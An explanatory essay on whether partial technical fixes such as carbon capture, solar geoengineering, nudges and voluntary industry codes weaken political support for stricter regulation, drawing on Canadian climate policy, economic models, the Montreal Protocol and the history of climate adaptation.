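# Do partial technical fixes erode political support for stronger regulation?

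## What the question asks

A partial technical fix, or partial fix, reduces a harm without removing its cause or requiring the strictest policy available. Examples include filters on factory chimneys and clean needles for people who continue to inject drugs. A stringent policy is a binding rule, tax or ban that targets the cause and burdens the people or firms it binds. Critics of partial fixes fear policy displacement, in which the fix itself reduces support for a stringent policy or the chance of its adoption. Defenders answer that partial fixes prevent harm now and may make stricter rules easier to pass. This debate is old in public health and climate policy, and people are now having it about technical research on AI safety.

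### A capture project and a lower carbon price

In November 2025 Canada's federal government and the oil-producing province of Alberta signed a memorandum on energy. It included Pathways, a plan by a group of oil companies to capture carbon dioxide at oil sands sites and store it underground. In the text the Prime Minister published, the federal government promised to extend its tax credits for carbon capture. It also agreed, "in consideration for the mutual commitments", to drop a cap on oil and gas emissions that had not yet taken effect.

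An agreement of May 2026 then lowered the planned carbon price in Alberta, which charges large industrial emitters for part of their emissions. The price was due to reach C$170 a tonne in 2030. It will now reach C$115 in that year and stop at C$140 in 2040, as the accounting firm EY reported in *Canada* (2026). The companies behind Pathways can get a further concession. Alberta gives each large plant an emissions benchmark and tightens it every year. These companies' benchmarks will tighten by 1% a year instead of 2% if they deliver their share of six million tonnes of carbon capture a year by 2035, according to the Government of Canada's *Advancing emissions reductions and expanded export capacity* (2026).

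The companies have so far captured nothing through Pathways, though they once aimed to cut 22 million tonnes by 2030. Stephenson (2026) reported in *Canada's oil producers target late 2027 for Pathways carbon capture decision* that they now expect to decide in late 2027 or early 2028 whether to invest. Krugel (2026) reported in *Imperial Oil CEO optimistic on progress toward firming up Pathways agreement* that they were still negotiating binding agreements at the end of October 2026, with a target date of 15 November.

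This looks like policy displacement, and environmental groups criticized it. In the Pembina Institute's *Weakened industrial carbon price harms Canada’s economic future, abandons international commitments*, the head of the clean-energy think tank said the deal delayed a meaningful carbon price until 2040. But the case for a causal link is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. Alberta had already frozen its price at C$95 in May 2025, six months before the memorandum, and EY attributes the freeze to US tariffs and worries about competitiveness. The Prime Minister of Canada gave another reason for the new schedule, saying that a glut of cheap credits had left the old system with little effect, so the agreement adds a minimum credit price from 2030. Companies also lose the gentler benchmarks if they fail to deliver the capture, so the fix is partly a condition of leniency as well as an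 excuse for it.

To establish displacement, one would have to show that Ottawa would have kept the cap, or the steeper price, if nobody had offered it a capture project. It might well have backed down anyway. Almost every real case has this problem, because nobody can observe how the same government would have acted without the fix.

### Three effects under one complaint

When people say that a fix "takes the pressure off", they may mean any of three things.

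Risk compensation occurs when people or firms take more risks because a safeguard has made them safer. The stock example is a driver who speeds up after buckling a seat belt. The economist Wagner (2021) points out in *Geoengineering* that if belts make fast driving safer, a driver may reasonably use some of that gain to go faster. The closest parallel in the Canadian bargain is a new export pipeline for at least a million barrels of oil a day. The two governments made the pipeline and Pathways depend on each other, so the carbon capture comes with more oil and therefore more carbon to capture. Risk compensation makes the benefit of a fix smaller than an engineer would calculate from the device alone.

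Crowding out of protective effort occurs when a fix leads other people to do less protective work. A foundation that would have paid to protect a forest may decide that the capture project is enough to deal with climate change, and spend its money on schools instead. Nobody has behaved more dangerously and no law has changed, but some protective work has not been done. This isn't necessarily a loss, because moving the money is desirable if the fix does the job better.

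Policy displacement occurs when a partial fix weakens political support for a stronger policy. For example, a voter may become less supportive of a carbon tax, or a carbon capture project may make it easier for a minister to drop an emissions cap. Policy displacement has the largest possible downside of the three, at least where the stronger policy would do much more than the fix, because losing that policy can harm the public more than the fix helps.

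We can learn little about one of these effects from evidence about another, because they involve different people making different decisions. Research on risk compensation might test whether the HPV vaccine, which protects against a sexually transmitted virus, changes sexual behaviour. Even if it found no change, a health ministry could still cut its cancer screening budget. An experiment on private effort might have people read about solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and then choose how much of their own money to spend on carbon offsets. But a person can keep buying offsets and vote against a carbon tax, or stop buying them because a tax seems the fairer way to share the cost.

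Risk compensation can even increase support for regulation, the opposite of policy displacement. If drivers respond to seat belts by speeding and more pedestrians die, the deaths might lead to a campaign for lower speed limits.

### Who responds, and to what

Much of the available research is on individuals and voters, because researchers can recruit them for experiments. Firms and governments are harder to study and may matter more. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* (2024), an explainer on solar geoengineering, reviews the public-opinion studies but acknowledges that they "tell us nothing about how corporations, interest groups, or governments might react". The Canadian bargain shows why this gap is serious. Two governments and five companies made it, and they could have done so without any voter changing their mind about carbon pricing.

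Unlike voters, firms have a direct stake in the answer. A company facing a costly rule gains if legislators believe that a cheaper fix will do, whether or not the company believes it. Governments have their own reasons to listen, such as jobs and tax revenue, and a fix lets them relax a rule while still claiming to act on the problem. So an experiment that finds no change in public support is reassuring about only one of the ways a fix could displace regulation. And if voters do become less supportive of a policy after reading about a fix, the policy may still survive, because legislatures do not follow public opinion that closely.

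People can respond to a fix when someone promises it, while researchers are working on it, or once it is in use. Risk compensation mostly happens once the fix is in use, since drivers have to be wearing a seat belt, or at least think they are. Policy displacement can begin with the promise. Wagner cites a 2008 op-ed by Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that presented solar geoengineering as an alternative while Congress was fighting over a climate bill, even though nobody could deploy it at the time.

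Promising a technical fix can also provide cover for a decision already made. Hamilton, in the EuTRACE Journal (2013), describes how Australia and the United States began promoting carbon capture after announcing that they would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. Hamilton treats this as a historical warning about geoengineering. But in this account the refusal came first, so the promise of carbon capture cannot have caused it, though it may have made the refusal easier to maintain.

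Losing support for stronger regulation is worst when a fix has only been promised, because the fix has not yet removed any harm to offset the loss. Research on a fix can affect support either way, since it can make the fix look closer but can also reveal side effects that make stronger regulation look better. Once a fix is in use, people can at least see how much it does.

### "Moral hazard" and its rivals

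People in climate debates usually call this "moral hazard", an insurance term for taking less care because someone else bears the loss. In *Geoengineering the Climate*, a review of schemes for deliberately altering the climate, Keith (2000) applied the term to those schemes. Keith asked whether "mere knowledge" of a cheap, low-risk method would weaken the political will to deal with the causes of warming.

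The simpler of Keith's two examples concerns forests and other natural stores of carbon. If countries put off emissions cuts because these stores look cheap, and the stores then leak, the delay was a mistake. In the other example, countries have a binding agreement to limit carbon dioxide in the air and later reduce it, backed by a coalition only just strong enough to hold. The climate turns out to be more sensitive than anyone expected, and someone proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the damage while concentrations peak. Keith argued that the sunshade could be the best option for society and still be a moral hazard if putting it up encouraged governments to retreat from the cuts they had agreed. Whether a fix is worth having is therefore a separate question from whether it displaces stronger regulation.

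The worry is older than Keith's use of the term. Wagner recounts that in the 1990s many environmentalists, including Al Gore, treated talk of adapting to climate change as a distraction from cutting emissions. Adaptation is now an ordinary part of climate policy. SRM360 still lists it as an open question whether adaptation slowed emissions cuts along the way.

Commentators were increasingly dismissing the concern about moral hazard by the time Lin (2013) took up the insurance analogy in a law review, and Lin thought this premature. Others accepted the concern but disliked the name. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, objected that "moral hazard" makes any trade-off between solar geoengineering and emissions cuts look like a moral failing. They preferred "crowding out", which is also an unfortunate term because it covers the private effort of foundations and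 households too. The insurance analogy is loose because there is no insurer or contract, and the people who would suffer if the fix failed may not be the ones who relaxed their efforts.

McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*, used the more exact term "mitigation deterrence" alongside "moral hazard". In the climate literature, "mitigation" means cutting emissions, and mitigation deterrence means that these cuts are reduced or delayed because another remedy exists or is on offer. The term covers both deliberate obstruction and unintended drift. McLaren also noted that the effect was hard to detect in practice, and considered the opposite possibility, that hearing about geoengineering might spur people to cut emissions more.

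"Mitigation deterrence" has become the more common academic term, but SRM360 prefers "displacement" because "deterrence" suggests a threat of harm. "Displacement" is also preferable because it can describe a policy losing its place in any field, including tobacco control and AI regulation, which have no "mitigation" in the climate sense.

### How much displacement would cancel the benefit?

A fix may be worth having even if it displaces policy. The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to illustrate when.

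Set the harm with no fix and no stringent policy at 1. The fix removes a share *f* of it. The stringent policy would remove a share *s* of whatever harm remains, and it passes with probability *p*. The fix lowers that probability by *d*. Without the fix, the expected harm is 1 − *ps*. With the fix, it is (1 − *f*)(1 − (*p* − *d*)*s*). The fix reduces expected harm if the second figure is smaller than the first, which works out as

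*d* < *f*(1 − *ps*) / (*s*(1 − *f*)).

If a policy would remove 80% of the harm and has a 30% chance of passing, a fix that removes 5% of the harm breaks even when it lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, to 25%. A fix that removes 20% breaks even at a fall of about 24 points, so it could still do some good even if it left the policy with little chance of passing. The table gives the break-even fall for other starting chances, with *s* kept at 0.8.

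| Share of harm the fix removes | Policy had a 10% chance | Policy had a 30% chance | Policy had a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 10% | no fall is large enough | 10.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 20% | no fall is large enough | 23.8 points | 13.8 points |

"No fall is large enough" means that the fix comes out ahead even if it ends any chance of the policy passing. This happens whenever *f* is greater than *ps*, the share of harm the policy was expected to remove without the fix. I suspect this arithmetic explains much of the disagreement. Two people may agree entirely about the fix, but if one thinks the stringent policy never had a chance, they will find the critics' worry almost irrelevant, while someone who thinks it was close to passing will find even a small drop in its chances alarming.

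A fix that has only been promised does worse. If the 20% fix has a one-in-four chance of ever working, its expected share is 5%, and the break-even fall drops from 24 points to 5.

The formula assumes that the fix and the policy act independently. If the fix only removes harm that the policy would have removed anyway, the two break-even points in the example fall to 4.7 and 23.3. The formula also ignores the costs and side effects of both the fix and the policy. The value of *f* has to be what remains after risk compensation. Finally, *d* can be negative, in which case the fix helps the policy and there is no trade-off.

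Delay is a more serious omission. The formula assumes that the policy passes or fails once, but governments often postpone policies, as Canada did with its carbon price. If the harm falls evenly over thirty years, a policy that is certain to be five years late, if it passes at all, loses a sixth of its effect. In the example, this reduces the policy's expected benefit by the same amount as the 5-point fall in its chance of passing. A poll that asked people whether they still supported the policy would not measure this loss.

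The formula also treats harm as if it accumulates smoothly and can be repaired later. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are permanent. If a stringent policy has to take effect before a point of no return, a modest delay can do far more harm than the formula implies. But irreversibility is also a reason to favor the fix, because the fix prevents deaths that would otherwise occur before the law passes.

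## The case that partial fixes weaken support for stronger rules

Critics of partial fixes usually accept that the fixes do some good. They think *d*, the fall in a stringent policy's chance of passing, is often large, and that people overlook it because nobody notices a law that never came to a vote. They offer four explanations of how a fix could lower that chance, and two economic models show how firms could lower it deliberately.

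### How a fix could displace a law

Legislators have little time and voters have little attention, so a problem has to seem pressing before many people will accept a costly rule to address it. Progress makes it seem less pressing. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a survey found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco companies. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of voluntary safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The economist Thomas Lyon explains in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine Regulation, that a coordinated programme like this can convince politicians and the public that an industry has already solved its most urgent problems, so they turn to something else. This can happen without anyone lying, and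 if the firms have dealt with the worst hazards, the rest may deserve less attention.

A cheap remedy also makes an expensive one look unnecessary. A carbon tax may seem worth its cost compared with doing nothing, but much less so compared with a cheap measure that promises some of the same benefit. This comparison is reasonable if people know how much the cheap measure does. Chater and Loewenstein, in *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, argue that people have badly overestimated "nudges", which are small changes to how choices are arranged, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Both worked in this field for years and now think that nudges have mostly had little or no effect, while the publicity around them persuades people "that more fundamental policy change is unneeded". If so, nudges combine a small *f* with a large *d*, which is the worst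 case for a partial fix.

Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by Negative Emissions Technologies*, describe this error as a gap between how well a fix seems to replace a stringent policy and how well it actually does. The gap tends to be wider when the policy serves several goals. Burning less coal slows warming and cleans the air around the power station, but removing carbon somewhere else doesn't clean that air. Someone who compares the two only by tonnes of carbon dioxide will overestimate how well carbon removal replaces burning less coal.

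All of this could be honest misjudgement, but firms that would have to pay for a strict rule have a reason to encourage it, because pointing to the fix is a more respectable way to argue for delay than pointing to their own costs. Chater and Loewenstein give the example of Keep America Beautiful, a group that ran a famous television advertisement against littering in 1971. Drinks and packaging companies sponsored the group while they fought "bottle bills", laws that let customers reclaim a deposit when they return a container. An anti-litter campaign can make roadsides cleaner without reducing the number of bottles produced.

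Governments can strengthen an industry's incentive to fight a strict rule by offering something easier if the rule fails. Lyon describes how the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, abandoned them by June, and announced subsidies and voluntary programmes later that year. Lyon is concerned with what an industry expects before such a defeat, since measures introduced afterwards cannot have caused it. If a tax would cost an industry $100 million and its defeat would bring nothing else, the industry has $100 million at stake. If it expects $20 million in subsidies after the tax fails, it has $120 million at stake and will lobby harder. It also has less reason to restrain itself in the meantime.

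The last explanation is that partial fixes can remove the visible failures and near misses that often prompt legislators to act. Suppose a chemical works near a town has frequent small leaks and a slight chance each year of a catastrophic one, and only moving the works would remove the risk of catastrophe. New valves stop nearly all the small leaks. Residents no longer smell gas and the council stops discussing the move, but a catastrophe is as likely as before. People similarly worry that developers could train away AI models' obvious misbehaviour while leaving more serious risks in place.

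This explanation is the hardest to turn into advice. The small leaks were injuring people, so it would be cruel to leave out the valves in the hope that more injuries would persuade the council. Critics can instead ask the works to publish its estimate of the remaining risk, or ask the council to approve the valves and the move together. The argument also holds only if the valves don't affect the risk of a catastrophic leak. If the same worn-out parts cause both kinds of leak, fewer small leaks may be good evidence that the town is safer.

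### Why a promise may be enough

By Markusson and colleagues' definition, even the "consideration" of another remedy can cause mitigation deterrence. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, use the history of climate policy to explain how. They divide that history into five periods, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own set of promised technologies. The periods follow the policy debate about targets, and governments typically adopted new kinds of target later than scientists and campaigners did.

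| Period | Main way of stating the goal in policy debate | Technologies on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Around the Rio summit, 1992 | Stabilize greenhouse gases in the air | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power |
| Around the Kyoto summit, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture |
| Around the Copenhagen summit, 2009 | Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture, including at plants that burn crops or wood |
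| Durban and Doha summits, 2011–12 | Keep within a total budget of emissions | Carbon removal |
| From the Paris summit, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More kinds of carbon removal, with solar geoengineering perhaps to follow |

In their account, each promise follows much the same pattern. Researchers use computer models to look for the cheapest way to meet a climate target, and they include a proposed technology that should lower the cost. In the modelled results, governments can then meet the target without abrupt or unpopular measures, so they keep to gradual ones. The technology arrives late, or hardly at all, while emissions continue. After this delay, governments can no longer meet the target without the technology, which was originally an optional way to save money. The remaining shortfall creates demand for the next promise.

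Discounting helps explain why a technology can affect the plan as soon as a modeller enters a price for it, even if nobody has built it. Economists usually count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today. Suppose a modeller assumes that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 35 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is worth about $36 now. A model that minimizes cost will therefore postpone any emissions cut that costs more than $36 a tonne today, if the later removal would meet the target equally well.

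McLaren and Markusson stress that the people making these promises may be sincere and that the delay may be visible only in hindsight. But Markusson and colleagues suggest that a fix may suit the owners of oil and gas assets best while it remains a promise, because a promise helps protect the value of their assets and a working plant costs money. They therefore doubt that better information would be enough to prevent deterrence. Telling a minister that carbon removal is a poor substitute for emissions cuts may correct a mistake, but the asset owners would still gain from delay.

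The promise of carbon removal can also displace more emissions cuts than the removal could make up for. In *Quantifying the Potential Scale of Mitigation Deterrence from Greenhouse Gas Removal Techniques*, McLaren imagines volunteers planting trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organizers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees may each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes in return, so 100 tonnes of removal could be used to justify 400 tonnes of emissions. Each claim would be reasonable if it were the only one. McLaren's worst-case estimate of up to 1.4°C of extra warming includes this kind of multiple counting.

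*Beyond 'doing both'* (2026), by researchers including Markusson, argues that the common reassurance that the world needs both carbon removal and emissions cuts is too vague to help. A company can agree to do both and still plan to remove most of its emissions later. The paper suggests specifying how much removal and cuts should each contribute and setting separate targets, so that a promise of more removal cannot quietly make up for smaller cuts.

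In *Attractions of delay*, McLaren, Willis and colleagues put the theory to 66 academics, business people, campaigners, students and others in nine workshops. Some participants thought carbon removal was too expensive or too limited to displace anything. Others expected somebody to step in once the technology was plainly failing, and one group said that "bullshit has a half-life". McLaren and colleagues reply that a small or costly technology can still be a political excuse for avoiding a much larger change, and that exposing an exaggerated promise does not always change policy.

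Most participants came to accept that deterrence was a real danger. But the organizers had given them scenarios in which it happened, so their agreement mainly shows that informed people find it plausible. One participant raised a better objection by asking whether Donald Trump would "even need an excuse" to do nothing about climate change. A government determined not to act doesn't need a promised technology as an excuse, so the promise matters most to governments that are undecided or need to look active.

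The historical evidence has a similar weakness. McLaren and Markusson, who draw their national examples mainly from Britain, argue that promises and weak policies encouraged each other. But weak policies alone could have produced much of the same sequence, since a government that has missed its targets will naturally look for new technology to close the gap.

### Restraining an industry just enough

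Economists have studied a more deliberate kind of displacement, in which firms improve their behaviour to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a situation where people who want a law have to inform themselves, organize and lobby to get it. In the model, firms can act first and restrain themselves just enough that the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

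Suppose a law would make the factories in a town cut their pollution by 60 tonnes. The residents value each tonne cut at $1 million, and a successful campaign for the law would cost them $20 million. If the firms do nothing, the residents will campaign, because they would gain $60 million for $20 million. But if the firms voluntarily cut 40 tonnes, the law would cut only 20 more, worth $20 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost. If the firms cut even slightly more than 40 tonnes, the campaign would cost the residents more than the law is worth to them, so they wouldn't campaign and the law wouldn't pass.

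Cutting pollution costs the firms $0.5 million a tonne. The table compares the two outcomes and includes a second town downstream that values the cuts just as much but has no say in the law.

| | Campaign and law | Voluntary cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution cut | 60 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| Residents' gain, after any campaign costs | $40 million | $40 million |
| Firms' costs | $30 million | $20 million |
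| Net gain to residents and firms | $10 million | $20 million |
| Downstream town's gain | $60 million | $40 million |
| Net gain to everyone | $70 million | $60 million |

If only the residents and the firms matter, displacing the law is an improvement, because the residents are as well off as they would have been with it and the firms save $10 million. These firms keep campaigners out of politics by giving them most of what they want, whereas an established company usually deters a competitor by making it less profitable to enter the market. Lyon adds that the residents still have the money they would have spent on the campaign, and can use it later if the firms' efforts disappoint them.

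The result changes if we include the downstream town, which loses $20 million without the law, twice what the firms save. Pre-emption can therefore do harm when many of the people who suffer from a problem take no part in the decision to campaign, with future generations as the extreme case.

It can also do harm if the residents cannot see what the firms are doing. Residents who could measure every tonne would campaign as soon as the firms cut less than 40. Otherwise, the firms could return to cutting 20 tonnes while the residents believed they were still cutting 40, which would leave the residents worse off than with the law. A law with inspectors might therefore be worth more than the tonnes it cuts.

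Firms make larger voluntary cuts when the threat of a law is more serious. If campaigning cost more than $60 million, nobody would campaign and the firms would do nothing. If it cost $5 million, they would have to cut 55 tonnes to prevent a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues present evidence that fits this pattern. They used rising membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that it led firms to release less toxic waste. This supports the idea that firms respond to political threats, though it doesn't show how many laws they avoided.

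### Waiting for someone else to act

In the example above, the firms cut pollution at once. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a longer contest among a firm, activists who can organize a boycott, and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

The delay comes from what economists call a war of attrition, in which each side waits because it would rather the other moved first. The regulator would prefer the firm to act voluntarily, because then it wouldn't have to write and enforce a rule. The firm would prefer voluntary restraint to a rule, but it would rather do nothing for as long as it can avoid one, so the harm continues while both wait.

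A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the harm done while waiting can cancel out the saving from not introducing a rule. Suppose a rule would cost the regulator $10 million to introduce, the problem does $1 million of harm a month, and each month there is a 10% chance that the firm will restrain itself. The regulator would wait ten months on average, during which the problem would do $10 million of harm, as much as the regulator saves by not introducing the rule. If the chance were 20%, the average wait would be five months and waiting would be worthwhile. But the firm has less reason to hurry if it knows the regulator is prepared to wait.

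Egorov and Harstad also find that an active regulator changes who gains from the contest between firms and activists. When there is one, firms restrain themselves to avoid public regulation, and the contest benefits firms and harms activists. Without one, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and the effects are reversed. The displacement view is therefore most convincing where a government is able and willing to regulate. Elsewhere, a voluntary measure may be the most anyone can get. Egorov and Harstad think their model fits the contrast between the United States, which has more activism and self-regulation, and Europe, where public regulation is more common.

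### What the displacement view predicts

If seeing progress makes a problem feel less urgent, people who learn about a partial fix should become less worried about the problem and less willing to support a strict policy. If support falls because people overestimate what a cheap remedy can do, telling them how little it does should restore most of that support. If the pressure for delay comes from firms that would have to pay for the policy, this information should make much less difference.

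Those firms should promote a fix most actively when a costly law is close, and lose interest once the threat has passed. They should put more effort into announcing the fix than into building it, at least when a promise is enough to delay the law. Steady investment in places where no law is likely would suggest another motive, such as profit. Voluntary programmes should be strongest where regulation is a serious threat, and they should reduce demand for laws among the people who would otherwise press for them. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests this last prediction in experiments on voters, activists and officials.

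If visible failures drive legislation, laws should follow accidents, and should stall where a fix has prevented small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. The broader view that partial fixes weaken support for strict laws would be less plausible if places that adopted a partial fix early passed such laws sooner than similar places that did not, or if support for those laws held steady or rose after the fix came into use.

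## The case that partial fixes leave support intact or raise it

Defenders of partial fixes think these fixes usually reduce a stringent policy's chance of passing only slightly, and sometimes increase it. A drastic remedy may alarm people into supporting stricter rules, and one that works may make those rules cheaper or create firms that want them. Many defenders add that it would be wrong to withhold a remedy from people who need it, even if their suffering helped a law pass.

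### Remedies that raise the alarm

Few people can judge for themselves how dangerous climate change is, so they take cues from what experts are willing to consider. When they hear that scientists are thinking about spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, they infer that the danger must be serious. Researchers call this effect a "clarion call".

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that warming will be catastrophic. The voter also thinks there is a 60% chance that scientists would propose solar geoengineering if they expected a catastrophe, and a 10% chance if they didn't. On hearing the proposal, the voter should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. Scientists might propose a more ordinary remedy 60% of the time if they expected a catastrophe and 50% of the time if they didn't, in which case the estimate should rise only to 23%. A clarion call, in which the proposal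 itself raises concern about warming, is therefore plausible for solar geoengineering and much less so for a chimney filter.

Aldy and Zeckhauser (2020) suggest in *Three Prongs for Prudent Climate Policy* that deploying solar geoengineering could be an "awful action alert". They compare it to March 2020, when the two largest daily falls in US share prices came on days with surprising news of drastic measures against COVID-19. The comparison is weak because those measures were also going to cost companies a great deal of money, which alone would have lowered share prices.

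People may also support emissions cuts because they dislike geoengineering and hope never to need it. The Royal Society's *Stop emitting CO2 or geoengineering could be our only hope* (2009) used that prospect to press for larger cuts. Shepherd (2009), who chaired the review behind the announcement, saw tentative signs of this effect in small focus groups but warned that people don't always do what they say they will.

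The Cultural Cognition Project's *Could geoengineering cool the climate change debate?* proposes a different explanation, which applies to people who dislike regulation. If the only remedy they hear about is restrictions on industry, they have a motive to dismiss the evidence of warming. Hearing about a remedy without restrictions, such as geoengineering, weakens that motive. But someone can accept the evidence and still oppose a carbon tax, perhaps because geoengineering now looks like the better answer.

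### Cheaper rules and new allies

A partial fix can also weaken opposition to a strict law by making it cheaper to comply with. Suppose a ban on a toxic solvent would cost the factories that use it $50 million, and a chemist then finds a less toxic replacement that lowers the cost to $10 million. The factories would have much less reason to fight the ban, and the company that sells the replacement would have a reason to support it. This works only if the fix helps people comply with the strict rule. A filter that halves the smoke from a coal plant, for example, doesn't make it cheaper to comply with a ban on coal.

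Political scientists and economists have extended this idea to series of policies, an approach called policy sequencing. In *Science* in 2015, Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that governments should often begin with measures that benefit particular industries, such as subsidies for renewable energy, because those industries then join the coalition for a carbon price. In *Nature Climate Change* in 2018, Michael Pahle and colleagues described several barriers that early policies can lower. Clean technology gets cheaper as firms build more of it, some firms and workers come to gain from climate policy, and officials learn how to run it. Action in one place can also make other governments less afraid of acting alone.

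Germany shows how the coalition can form. From 1991 the law required electricity companies to buy renewable power at a favourable price. When in 1997 the government proposed reducing the payments, metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined environmentalists in protest, and in 2000 parliament passed a more generous law. In 2002 California required its utilities to buy more renewable power, and its carbon market began in 2013.

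The order of events doesn't prove that the first policy caused the second, because voters who care about the climate tend to elect governments that adopt both. The subsidies may still have mattered, since a wind turbine manufacturer has jobs and profits to defend even when voters turn to other issues.

Sequencing can also go wrong if the early measure benefits companies that later oppose stricter rules. Replacing a coal plant with a gas plant lowers emissions, but the owner of the new gas plant will want to run it for decades and will probably oppose a rule that closes it. An oil company with carbon capture equipment may welcome a carbon price that its competitors find harder to pay, but it will still oppose limits on selling oil.

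### The Montreal Protocol

The most encouraging precedent for defenders of partial fixes is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids. Governments tightened the treaty repeatedly as substitutes improved.

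| Year | What governments agreed for industrial countries | Substitutes at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFCs by the end of the 1990s | Few for refrigeration; firms had recently revived their research |
| 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 | Producers were building large plants to make substitutes |
| 1992 | End CFCs by 1996, and limit HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone | HFCs, which do not damage ozone, were on sale |
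| 2007 | End HCFCs sooner | HFCs were in wide use |
| 2016 | Cut HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, by 85% by 2036 | Refrigerants with little warming effect were on sale |

The threat of strict regulation did much to bring about substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986, with treaty negotiations approaching, the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

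The prospect of substitutes for CFCs probably made it easier to tighten the Montreal Protocol. Expert panels told governments which uses of CFCs industry could now give up, and at what cost. The large chemical companies could expect to sell the substitutes at higher prices, so a ban on CFCs was no longer simply a loss to them.

But the science was also becoming more alarming. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and aircraft measurements in 1987 linked it to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that month that it would stop making CFCs. Governments might have tightened the treaty after this news even with worse substitutes, though presumably more slowly and with more exemptions.

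An earlier episode in the same history fits the displacement view better. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to propellants they already had. Public interest then faded. A 1980 federal proposal to limit other uses of CFCs was never adopted, and American CFC use soon began to grow again. The ban on spray cans may have made the problem look solved, though a new administration hostile to regulation would also explain the lull.

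The contrast suggests that the treaty made the later substitutes less politically risky. Governments introduced HCFCs and HFCs under a binding schedule that they reviewed every few years, and they later restricted both. American regulators had no such schedule after 1978, so firms could act as if no further restrictions would follow.

### When research exposes a bad fix

Defenders of research on a fix argue that the research can also protect a stringent policy by showing that the fix doesn't work. Their main example is ocean iron fertilization, which would remove carbon dioxide by adding iron to parts of the ocean where algae lack it. The algae should multiply and absorb carbon, some of which should sink to the deep ocean when they die. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, recount that the idea seemed to be a complete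 answer to global warming when two scientists proposed it in 1988. One of them reportedly joked that "half a tanker of iron" would be enough to start an ice age.

Critics warned that even safe experiments with iron fertilization at sea would create a moral hazard. Researchers then ran more than a dozen, and the results cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Policy reports became less favourable to the idea, and funders turned to other kinds of carbon removal. Bodansky and Parker cite a later survey in which fewer than 10% of experts who favoured a mix of carbon removal methods wanted to include iron fertilization. They argue that if researchers had stayed in the laboratory, claims for the method would have gone untested, and governments might have tried it on a large scale in a crisis.

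This shows that research can reduce confidence in a promised fix, but it did so here because the results were bad. Better results would have made the scheme more attractive, and Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that research on solar geoengineering may turn out differently. A failed fix helps a stringent policy only if attention returns to that policy, but here funders moved on to other forms of carbon removal, which is the succession of promises that McLaren and Markusson describe.

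Some fixes are also harder to test on a small scale. In *Solar Climate Intervention*, a collection of letters in Issues in Science and Technology replying to Bodansky and Parker, a Lancaster University researcher points out that a small experiment can show how particles react in the upper atmosphere but would reveal little about how the whole climate would respond. Learning that would require a long, global intervention, which would amount to deployment.

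Bodansky and Parker's other example is Britain, where the government received detailed advice on geoengineering in 2009 and then funded three research projects on solar geoengineering, which ended in 2014. British emissions fell by more than 30% in the decade or so after the advice, and in 2019 Britain adopted a legally binding target of net zero emissions. This is hard to reconcile with a large displacement effect, but Bodansky and Parker accept that nobody knows what Britain would have done without the research. British agencies have since announced £67 million for climate engineering research, according to *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance*.

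### The long resistance to adaptation

Adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls or planting drought-tolerant crops, is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when people withhold a remedy for fear that it will weaken support for stronger regulation. Pielke, Prins and colleagues recall in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (2007) that policymakers in the 1980s saw adaptation as an important option. Advocates of emissions cuts later saw it as a distraction. Al Gore called it "a kind of laziness" in 1992, the year governments signed the United Nations climate convention.

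The convention mentioned adaptation, but negotiators concentrated on emissions. Many feared that talking about adaptation would look like giving up on emissions cuts. Rich countries also had a financial reason to put off the discussion, because the convention obliged them to help poorer countries pay for adaptation. Some large developing countries worried that accepting the money would lead to demands that they limit their own emissions.

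Countries already suffering from floods and droughts pushed back, and in the 2002 Delhi Declaration developing countries called for more attention to adaptation. *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation at the UNFCCC* (Singh and Bose 2018) dates the change to 2007, when negotiators first treated adaptation as an independent pillar of climate policy. Gore also came to support adaptation, saying in a 2008 interview with The Economist that "I've changed my mind" and that poor countries needed help (quoted in Pielke 2008, *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*).

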